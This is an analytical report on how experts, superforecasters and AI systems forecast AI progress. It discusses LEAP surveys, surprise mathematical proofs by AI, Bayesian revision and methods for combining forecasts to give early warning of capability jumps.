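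LEAP's experts were far more cautious in forecasting general abilities than in forecasting a benchmark a few months ahead. In the spring 2026 survey, they forecast when most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the overall probability reaches 50% closer to 2057.

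### The Millennium Prize forecast and the Riemann proof

LEAP's forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems came from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

The Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof came about 12 and 14 months after the survey closed. The median expert gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, which implies about a 5% chance by late November 2026 if the probability is spread evenly over the period. The low forecast for 2027 may still prove right, because the Clay institute's waiting period could delay recognition past that year. But the institute could recognise a proof published in 2026 or 2027 by the end of 2030, and the median expert gave only a 20% chance of a recognised solution by then.

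How far a forecaster should revise after such a surprise depends on what else they believed. Suppose a panelist gave a 10% chance that AI was close to being able to solve problems of this kind, and put the chance of a proof by November 2026 at 40% if it was and 1% if it wasn't. The panelist's overall forecast would be 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%, close to the median expert's. After the proof, Bayes' rule raises the 10% to 82%, so a forecaster who had given low odds could reasonably change their mind almost completely about AI in mathematics. The same proof is much weaker evidence about AI's ability to run a company or design a useful experiment, where nobody can check each step by computer.

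The panelists gave their forecasts before either proof, so the forecasts cannot show how experts responded to the news. The closest evidence is the jump in the prediction market's odds on P versus NP. Traders choose when to take part and can profit from moving early, so they may have revised their views much faster than a panel of specialists would.

### Has disagreement widened?

Experts disagreed widely in LEAP's first three surveys. On drug discovery, for example, the most optimistic quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10%. LEAP found a roughly even split between disagreement among experts and individual experts' uncertainty, but it measured this only once, in 2025, so the result doesn't show a trend.

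Answers to the repeated question about AI's impact suggest that opinion converged a little, since superforecasters moved towards experts and more experts chose the same level. But the public barely moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

A survey of economists helps explain why more evidence of AI progress might not bring forecasters closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and several universities surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic outcomes overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, they are capable assistants that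 can handle half of day-long freelance software jobs.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Even so, the median forecast for annual growth was 2.5%, only slightly above the usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. Economists mentioned base rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and the way earlier technologies had spread. Assuming rapid progress, they expected growth to be 3.5% and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their overall forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied far more.

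Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement about the long run in the survey was over how the economy would perform at a given pace of AI progress, rather than how likely each pace was. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. They forecast growth of 2.8% and 2.2%, and the difference comes entirely from their views about AI progress. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 25% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 6% growth with it and the other 3%. Their forecasts are then 3.0% and 2.25%, because they disagree about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

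News of a jump in AI capability would bring the first pair's forecasts together and push the second pair's further apart. If the first pair both become 75% sure of rapid progress, they both forecast 3.5%. If the second pair both become 75% sure, they forecast 5.0% and 2.75%, and the gap between them triples from 0.75 to 2.25 points, even though neither has put more weight on a prior or doubted the news. Because most economists resemble the second pair, their growth forecasts could diverge sharply after a clear jump in capability. Karger and colleagues surveyed each group only once, so nobody has yet observed such a divergence.

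LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe have a similar structure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Panelists with high and low forecasts agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on that scale.

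### Conflicting reports about acceleration

Forecasters in late 2026 also had to interpret seemingly contradictory reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published on November 5 and based on internal company data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. A month earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

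Both reports could be accurate, since they cover different companies and METR looked only at well-specified tasks. Both are also hard to check. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of the estimate. Google DeepMind was assessing itself, and its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later gave a different assessment. In an interview published on November 29, he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

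A small experiment gives some independent support for faster research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one task, and improvements in a program's running time are unusually easy to measure. Because the experiment compared two AI models, it also doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

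Evidence from less tidy work is weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR's November measurements included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year before. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

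The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that this gap discredits the best-known forecasts. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's task lengths with data that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies. For September 1, 2026, an extrapolation gives an 80% task length of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

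Part of this gap arises because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from other benchmarks. It is almost nine times the 3.1 hours METR had measured in May. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also discusses the objection that employees may ask for things no system could do. But even METR's 3.1 hours is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Forecasters predicting how much AI will change ordinary work should therefore discount benchmark results heavily, even if the benchmark measures what it is meant to.

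Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports a similar view with benchmark data. It finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. It is unclear whether abilities that are harder to check have also accelerated.

### Which view fits the record

Patton and Timmermann's idea that forecasters rely more on their priors when conditions change fits the level of these forecasts better than the changes in them. LEAP's panelists followed the long-run trend in task lengths for 2026 and expected a slowdown after that, and economists expected growth to stay near its usual rate. Both groups clearly gave their priors a lot of weight, but without a comparable survey from a calmer period, we can't tell whether they gave them more weight than usual. On the one question that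 was repeated, experts and superforecasters moved their forecasts closer together and in the direction the news suggested, which is evidence against a heavier reliance on priors.

There is also little evidence that the panel updates faster after a shock. An average revision of 0.20 or 0.39 levels in nine months is slow compared with the markets' response to the Riemann proof, but both LEAP surveys came before the proofs. Estimating information rigidity as Coibion and Gorodnichenko did for economists would require the panel to answer the same questions again, ideally several times.

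The evidence is strongest that forecasters interpret the same information differently. Over the same nine months, people revised their forecasts by more than a level in opposite directions, although some of that is noise. Naam and METR started from overlapping evidence and emphasised different parts of it. Economists who agree about AI's capabilities still disagree about its effects. However, Hanson's objection applies here. An economist who expects even very capable AI to raise growth by only one percentage point is probably relying on how electricity and computers spread, which is a prior about economies even if it looks like an interpretation of the news about AI.

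How well base rates worked depended on which one a forecaster chose. Extending the long-run trend in task lengths gave 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, and METR had measured almost that by May. The trend was a little too slow, but far more accurate than assuming that progress would stop. Only one Millennium Prize Problem had been solved in 25 years, which gave almost no reason to expect two solutions in one autumn. The economists' base rate, that new technologies take decades to raise growth noticeably, has not failed yet, but their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 have barely been tested.

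## How to read expert views after a jump in AI capability

The experts who answered LEAP's question about AI's impact on two occasions changed their answers only a little, although AI systems had improved quickly in between. Forecasters who revise only slightly may be ignoring good evidence or rightly discounting weak evidence. The size of a revision doesn't show which, so a reader also needs the forecaster's reason and some way to check it.

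### One revision, several possible reasons

Suppose a forecaster expects an AI model to score 40 on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The model scores 70, and the forecaster raises their estimate of its true capability to 46. If the noise in the score also has a standard deviation of 10 points, the weighting rule gives the prior and the result equal weight, so the best estimate is 55 and the forecaster has underreacted.

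But the forecaster may suspect that test questions leaked into the model's training data, and so put the standard deviation of the noise at 20. The noise variance is then 400, against 100 for the prior, so the prior gets a weight of 0.8. The best estimate is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 46, which is the forecaster's answer. Other beliefs can also lead to 46.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Standard deviation of the noise | Points the forecaster thinks leaks added | Best estimate |
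|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 55 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 46 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 46 |
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 46 |

In the third row, the forecaster held the prior more firmly than they admitted. The last row may be the better way to think about leaks, since leaks raise scores.

A second test can help separate these cases. Suppose the model scores 70 again on new questions that can't have leaked, with a noise standard deviation of 10. A forecaster who stopped at 46 because the first score seemed noisy should now move to about 57, while one who stopped there because of a firm prior should move only to 50. A forecaster who stays at 46 can no longer give leaked questions as the reason.

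A reason for discounting a result is also more convincing if the forecaster gave it before seeing the result. If someone would have accepted a score of 35 without question but suspects leaks when the score is 70, they are discounting only the evidence they dislike.

Other evidence can sometimes rule out a reason. Some forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to approach 90% in 2025, but it reached only about 80%. They could argue that flawed questions made a higher score impossible. Epoch AI doubts this because separate analyses suggest only 5–10% of the questions are flawed, which would still allow a score of 90% or more.

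### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts surveyed 738 AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. In the first survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. By the second survey, that date had moved to 2047, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The survey did not follow the same people, however. Researchers in the first sample had published at two conferences, and those in the second at any of six conferences and journals. A change of sample can shift the average even if nobody changes their mind. If half the respondents expect a milestone in 2040 and half in 2060, the average is 2050. If three-quarters of the next sample come from the 2040 group, the average falls to 2045. The makeup of the sample matters here because researchers who took their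 first degree in Asia expected the milestone significantly sooner than those who took it in North America.

The new venues probably don't explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences had opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The surveys still can't show how any individual revised their forecast, but LEAP's repeated question can.

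The date of a forecast matters as much as who made it. The 2023 survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after the AI researchers answered it. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem. That order now looks wrong, because the Riemann proof came three years after the survey. But the researchers answered before the progress of 2024 and 2025, so their error doesn't show that they were slow to respond to it.

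The date of a response can matter even within one survey. Panelists who answered LEAP's spring 2026 survey before METR published its result for Mythos Preview couldn't have taken that result into account.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes its revisions easier to interpret by publishing their dates and reasons. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI Futures Project (2026) reports that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The reasons included results from newly tested models and a new version of METR's task-length measurements. The new version changed how METR measures progress, so only part of the revision is a response to new capabilities.

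### Near and distant questions

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also forecast when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the year by which they gave AI a 50% chance of success moved only one year earlier on average. The corresponding year for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. During the pandemic, by contrast, economists revised their inflation forecasts for the current quarter but hardly changed those for the following year.

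The 48-year shift may exaggerate how much the researchers changed their minds. If a forecaster's probability rises by half a percentage point a year around the 50% mark, adding 10 points brings the 50% date forward by 20 years. If the probability rises by 10 points a year, the same addition brings the date forward by only one year. Comparing the probabilities people give for a fixed year is therefore better. The date for full automation had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so it may not be a stable measure of opinion.

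Comparing forecasts for the near and distant future also reveals a forecaster's assumptions. For example, the LEAP experts' forecasts of task lengths made sense only if growth was about to slow sharply.

### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked about full automation in two ways: when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the gap has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys since 2016.

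Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Before the version about occupations, respondents also had to forecast the automation of four jobs, including surgeon, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that thinking through specific examples may have shifted people's answers.

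Smaller differences in wording matter too. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the chance that machines could do every task by a given year, and the other half for the year by which that chance would reach a given level. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. Even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 survey's combined figure of 37, so wording alone doesn't explain the shift between the surveys. If a question's wording stays the same, changes in the answers can show which way opinion is moving, even if the answers are a poor guide to when something will happen.

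A question in LEAP's first survey caused a dispute over what its answers meant. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each as the best match at the end of that year. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the experts had estimated a share of panelists rather than a probability.

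In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal shows how much an expert's own probability of rapid progress can differ from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". If an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, the expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who expects a 23% share believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

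Nobody knows how the panelists interpreted the question, which ran to three and a half pages. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. LEAP's team corrected the report and defended the design. In 2030 people may disagree about how fast progress was, but the team can count the panelists' votes and score the forecasts. titotal accepts that scoring is useful, but would also ask panelists directly for the probability of rapid progress. The dispute concerns only one of 18 questions, and LEAP's team says it doesn't affect the main findings.

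Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still described the 23% as a chance in a December blog post, after the original error had been corrected. Summaries can also blur definitions. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the spring 2026 survey says that artificial general intelligence must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote says it must outperform the best human. Forecasters could reasonably give quite different dates for these two thresholds.

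Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that a blog summary of another LEAP survey, on when AI would beat superforecasters, left out important nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in whether AI beats them.

### What would change the forecaster's mind

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped create LEAP, collected forecasts from political experts over almost 20 years and reported the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. In one part of the study, experts estimated in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Tetlock could then use Bayes' rule to calculate how much each expert should revise their view after the event.

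Suppose an expert is 80% sure of their own view, and gives an outcome a 20% chance if that view is right and 60% if the rival view is. If the outcome occurs, their confidence should fall to 57%. Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. According to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, surprised foxes made about 59% of the revision they should have made, and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, the fox's confidence would fall to about 67% and the hedgehog's to about 76%.

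The investment research firm CXO Advisory notes in its summary of the book that the media tend to seek out decisive hedgehogs. The experts quoted most after a jump in AI capability may therefore be those who revise their views least.

LEAP's panelists did not make such commitments, but some of the reasons they gave are almost as useful. One expert cited the president of the Clay institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the Millennium Prize Problems. Anyone who gave low odds for that reason should have revised sharply after the Navier–Stokes solution and the Riemann proof, but an expert whose reason was the institute's two-year wait before recognising a solution has less to revise.

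A decisive result is harder to name when the question is broad. In a survey on whether AI would speed up AI research, METR (2025) concluded that no single benchmark allowed a faithful comparison, and it defined progress by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' economic value. A forecaster using such a definition can still say in advance what evidence should persuade the panel.

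### Excuses after a miss

Tetlock also catalogued the defences experts offered when they were wrong. They said they had been right but early, almost right, or unlucky, and any of these can be true.

Forecasters can fairly say they were just early if the process they described is under way and they had allowed for delay. Demis Hassabis thought Google DeepMind might solve a Millennium Prize Problem, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, within a year and a half. OpenAI released a solution about 20 months after he said this. Hassabis was only slightly early about what AI could do, but wrong about which company would do it first.

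Forecasters who say they were wrong only about the timing should still lose some confidence in their theory, even when the defence is fair. Suppose someone is 50% sure of a theory under which a breakthrough has an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Under the rival theory, the chance is 10%. If the breakthrough doesn't happen by then, Bayes' rule implies that their confidence in the theory should fall to 18%. The theory may still turn out to be right, but a forecaster who remains 50% sure hasn't accounted for the miss. The defence is weakest when the forecaster won't give a new date.

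Forecasters can fairly say they were "almost right" when a small accident decided the outcome. That defence wouldn't excuse the median LEAP expert's forecast of 14% on the hard coding benchmark. GPT-5.2 soon solved five of the 15 problems, or 33%, and with two fewer it would still have scored 20%. Bad luck is a better defence here, because a score based on so few problems is noisy.

If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 10% chance, bad luck is a reasonable explanation. If the forecaster gave 20 unrelated events a 10% chance each, about two should happen. If eight do, the forecaster was almost certainly too confident that they wouldn't happen.

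### What a wide spread means

Grace and colleagues point out that when forecasters give very different answers, few of them can be close to the truth. Some of them may still be well informed. For example, if two people in a panel of ten have used an unreleased model that the others haven't seen, their extra knowledge would widen the spread of forecasts.

Job titles do little to identify the better-informed forecasters, and the reasons that individual forecasters give are more useful. In LEAP's first three surveys, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between the groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

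The midpoint of a wide range of expert forecasts can be a poor basis for planning if the experts hold rival theories, although it is a sensible estimate if they are all estimating the same thing with independent errors. Suppose half of them expect AI to automate AI research in 2028 and half expect it in 2046. The midpoint is 2037, which nobody expects. A government that needs five years to prepare and plans for 2037 would start in 2032, four years too late if the first group is right. It would do better to work out what preparation is worthwhile under each theory, and which early results would favour one over the other.

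A jump in capability may provide such a result. Suppose one group of experts had given AI a 15% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by November 2026, and another had given it 1%. A reader who had trusted both groups equally should be about 94% confident after the Riemann proof that the first group has the better theory of AI in mathematics. On the next question of that kind, the reader should stay close to the first group's forecast, even if the panel is as divided as before.

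## How to combine forecasts for early warning

A government watching for a jump in AI capability could use a panel's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts but tends to change late. Combining forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person but keeps the ones everyone shares.

### Why the median moves late

Suppose 100 forecasters start out expecting that the longest task an AI system can complete next year will take 4 hours, and the right answer is 10. Each then sees a private signal that averages 10 hours with a standard deviation of 2, and gives it the same weight as the shared prior. Their forecasts will average about 7 hours, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging all 100 forecasts reduces the random error to 0.1 hours, but the result is still about 3 hours too low, and it would be even with 10,000 forecasters.

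Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that makes this exact:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

In the example, that is 10 − 1 = 9. Averaging removes only as much error as there is disagreement among the forecasts, so it helps little when the panel's members rely on the same prior.

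Choosing better weights doesn't help either, because if every forecast is 3 hours too low, so is any weighted average of them. *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (Lee and Seregina, 2023) shows that professional forecasters in the European Central Bank's survey often overstate or understate growth together. The combined COVID-19 forecasts were likewise least accurate when the trend changed direction.

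### Correcting for the lag

Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression suggests a simple correction. If their coefficient b is 0.5, the consensus will on average need to move further in the same direction by half of its latest revision:

corrected forecast = new consensus + b × (new consensus − old consensus)

If a panel cuts its growth forecast from 2.0% to 1.0%, the corrected forecast is 1.0 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = 0.5%. The panel has moved two-thirds of the way from 2.0% to 0.5%, and the correction makes the remaining third of the change.

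Forecasters often update faster after a break, so a coefficient estimated in calm times may overcorrect. The table applies coefficients from earlier research to the same cut from 2.0% to 1.0%.

| Situation | Actual b | Best forecast | Error of the consensus | Error after correcting with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times | 0.5 | 0.50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| After a natural disaster | 0.27 | 0.73% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
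| After the 2001 attacks, twelve countries | −0.09 | 1.09% | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| After the 2001 attacks, US, thirteen variables | −0.33 | 1.33% | 0.33 | 0.83 |

The correction helps only if the actual b is more than half the value used in the correction. It barely helps after a disaster, and after the attacks it would have made forecasts much worse. Using half the estimated b is safer. The full correction suits slow changes better, such as the start of a recession, when b stays high for several quarters.

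The correction also has no effect unless someone on the panel has revised their forecast. Nobody can yet estimate b for AI forecasts, because LEAP has repeated only one question, and only once.

### Giving recent forecasts more weight

Some of the lag comes from people who haven't looked at the question lately. Suppose 60 panelists gave a 10% chance of some capability six months ago, and 40 others gave a 40% chance this week. The median is 10%. If each forecast loses half its weight every month, the 60 old forecasts together have less weight than a single new one, and the weighted median is 40%.

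Metaculus gives more weight to recent predictions in its main community forecast. That evidently wasn't enough to keep its Riemann forecast up to date, probably because too few people revisited a question that seemed decades from an answer. Recency weighting can also give too much influence to people who react to every headline. And it gives less weight to someone who checks the question and changes nothing, unless the survey lets people confirm an old forecast.

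### Pushing probabilities away from the middle

The average of several people's probabilities is often too close to 50%. If they each reach 70% from different evidence, someone who had all of it could be more confident. Extremizing corrects for this by raising the odds, p / (1 − p), to a power above 1. With a power of 2, 70% becomes 84%. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested an extremizing method with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. The method was more accurate than several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

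The usual version of extremizing can harm early warning because it pushes every probability below 50% towards zero. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. Squaring the odds would have cut that to 6%, about a year before the Navier–Stokes solution.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue for pushing the combined forecast away from the base rate instead. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so an average counts it several times. Suppose the base rate is 5% and two forecasters with unrelated evidence both reach 30%. Each forecaster has raised the odds about eightfold. Someone with both pieces of evidence would raise them about 66-fold, to a probability of 78%. The usual method of squaring the odds of the 30% forecast pushes it away from 50% and gives 16%.

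But if both forecasters had read the same report, the right answer would be 30%. Lichtendahl and colleagues find that when forecasters have information in common, we should extremize their average less, and sometimes move it back towards the base rate. After a jump in AI capability, most panelists will have seen the same few results, so a large adjustment would be hard to justify.

### Asking what others will say

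A panel's organisers usually can't tell how much evidence its members share. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll address this by asking each person for a forecast and a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. People with private evidence will expect others to be closer to the view based on shared evidence. A gap between the average forecast and the average guess therefore suggests that the average forecast gives too little weight to the members' private evidence.

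Suppose public information points to a task length of 4 hours. Half the panel has only that, so they answer 4 to both questions. The other half also have private signals that average 8 hours, the correct answer. They give public and private information equal weight, so they forecast 6. If they reason correctly about the rest of the panel, they guess that others will average 4.5. The mean forecast is then 5 and the mean guess 4.25. Palley and Soll's simplest correction, the minimal pivot, adds the gap to the mean forecast:

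5 + (5 − 4.25) = 5.75 hours

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes adding twice the gap, which gives 6.5. Both estimates are still too low, but closer than the average. Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments in which people estimated things like calories, grocery prices and basketball results. The stronger correction beat the simple average in all twelve, by margins from under 1% to about 30%.

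Those tasks are very different from forecasting a technological break, and only the basketball games were about the future. In Palley and Soll's experiments with biased coins, the minimal pivot also helped less when the true probability was close to 0 or 1, and a break in any given month is a similarly rare event. The method is probably more useful for forecasting quantities, such as task lengths, and it requires only one extra question.

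### Changing the weights after a break

If some forecasters do better in turbulent times, a panel could give them more weight after a break. Lee and Seregina tried this with the European survey and got more accurate combined forecasts than with equal weights. Their method deals only with breaks that have already happened, so it can improve later forecasts but can't provide early warning.

New weights also require data from the new period, which is scarce at first. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, combined a survey of professional forecasters on US inflation with a statistical model, and estimated the weights from the latest 16 quarters. The estimated weights did somewhat better than equal weights for the current quarter and somewhat worse for a year ahead, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

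A shorter window adapts faster but is noisier, and the best length is hard to know in advance. When Krüger forecast exchange rates from past data, the best window was 250 trading days for the Canadian dollar and 2,500 for the British pound.

### Calculating the chance of a break

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, offer a way to estimate the probability of a break as each new figure arrives. Their algorithm tracks the "run length", the number of observations since the last break. It also needs a hazard rate, the assumed chance of a break at each step. For each new observation, the algorithm does the following:

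1. For every possible run length, calculate how likely the new observation was, given only the data from that run.
2. Multiply this by the run's current probability and by 1 minus the hazard rate. The result is the probability that the run continues.
3. Repeat the multiplication with the hazard rate itself, and add up the results for all runs. The total is the probability that a new run starts after this observation.
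4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Forecast the next value from each run separately, then average these forecasts using the probabilities as weights.

Suppose a monthly measure of AI progress has long varied around its trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each month there is a 2% chance of a break, which would shift the level by an unknown amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the measure comes in 3 points above trend one month, the probability that a break has occurred rises to 27%, and the forecast for the next month rises to 0.7 points above trend. If the next figure is also 3 points above trend, the probability rises to 96% and the forecast to 2.7 points above trend. If the next figure is back on trend, the probability drops to about 5%.

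The weight on the old trend therefore falls as evidence builds up, without anyone having to decide when to abandon it. But the probability of a jump depends on the assumed hazard rate. With a rate of 0.2%, it is 4% after the first of the same two surprises and 70% after the second. People who disagree about how often technologies jump will therefore also disagree about whether to raise the alarm, and the first surprises can widen the gap between their estimates. Here the gap grows from about 2 percentage points to 23 and then 26, and only a longer run of surprises would narrow it.

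Adams and MacKay ran the algorithm on measurements from a well, daily share returns from 1972 to 1975 and a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated breaks matched visible jumps. Adams and MacKay didn't count misses or false alarms, so these examples demonstrate the algorithm but don't test its accuracy. AI data are also less suitable because new results arrive irregularly and METR has changed how it measures task lengths, a change that could look like a break in the series.

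### Disagreement as an alarm

Disagreement is easier to track, since any panel produces it, and it can rise sharply around large shocks. Krüger combines two inflation forecasts and splits the combination's expected score, which reflects how large an error the combined forecast itself implies, into the average uncertainty of the two forecasts and the disagreement between them. For current-quarter inflation between 1994 and 2024, disagreement made up 7% of the expected score on average, but 46.6% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52.4% in the second quarter of 2020.

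Both spikes in disagreement came after major news: Lehman Brothers had failed in September 2008, and lockdowns had begun in March 2020. The professionals knew this and correctly predicted lower inflation, while the statistical model had only older data, so the disagreement measured how far the model lagged behind the news.

For forecasts a year ahead, disagreement averaged 3% and peaked at 16% in 2001. In the current-quarter forecasts, the inflation surge of 2021 produced no spike comparable to those of 2008 and 2020. An alarm based on this measure would have gone off in 2008 and 2020, when the shocks were already in the news, and probably missed the 2021 surge, which surprised most economists.

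Disagreement also fails to give warning when experts all make the same mistake, as the wind experts did. It can even shrink after a shock if inattentive forecasters catch up. A more useful signal might be a widening gap between a simple trend line and the forecasts of people who have just updated, since it shows that someone has seen a reason to depart from the trend. Krüger's spikes were roughly this kind of signal. But the gap will give early warning only if those people have information that the public doesn't.

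### How often an alarm would be right

As with tests for jumps in technology, most warnings from even a good alarm will be false if breaks are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a break each month, and an alarm goes off in 80% of months with a break and 10% of months without one. In 1,000 months, it would go off correctly 16 times and falsely 98 times on average, so about 14% of its warnings would be right.

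Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. Even if the alarm detected every break, only 17% of its warnings would be correct. That share would be 45% if it detected 80% of breaks but went off in only 2% of ordinary months.

A 14% chance of a break can still justify acting. A response is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of a break, so at 14% a government should be willing to spend up to about a seventh of that loss. Cheap responses, such as a second test, are more likely to meet this condition than expensive ones.

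### AI systems as frequent forecasters

Expert panels are slow and expensive to survey, while an AI system can answer the same questions every day. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on questions drawn from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

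Similarly, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus by only 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

On ForecastBench, the median forecast seems to have given late warning. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's superforecaster baseline by 2028, according to Good Judgment. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. AI systems matched the baseline within five months, though matching it is a little easier than beating it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had earlier projected parity in late 2026 by extending a straight line through past scores.

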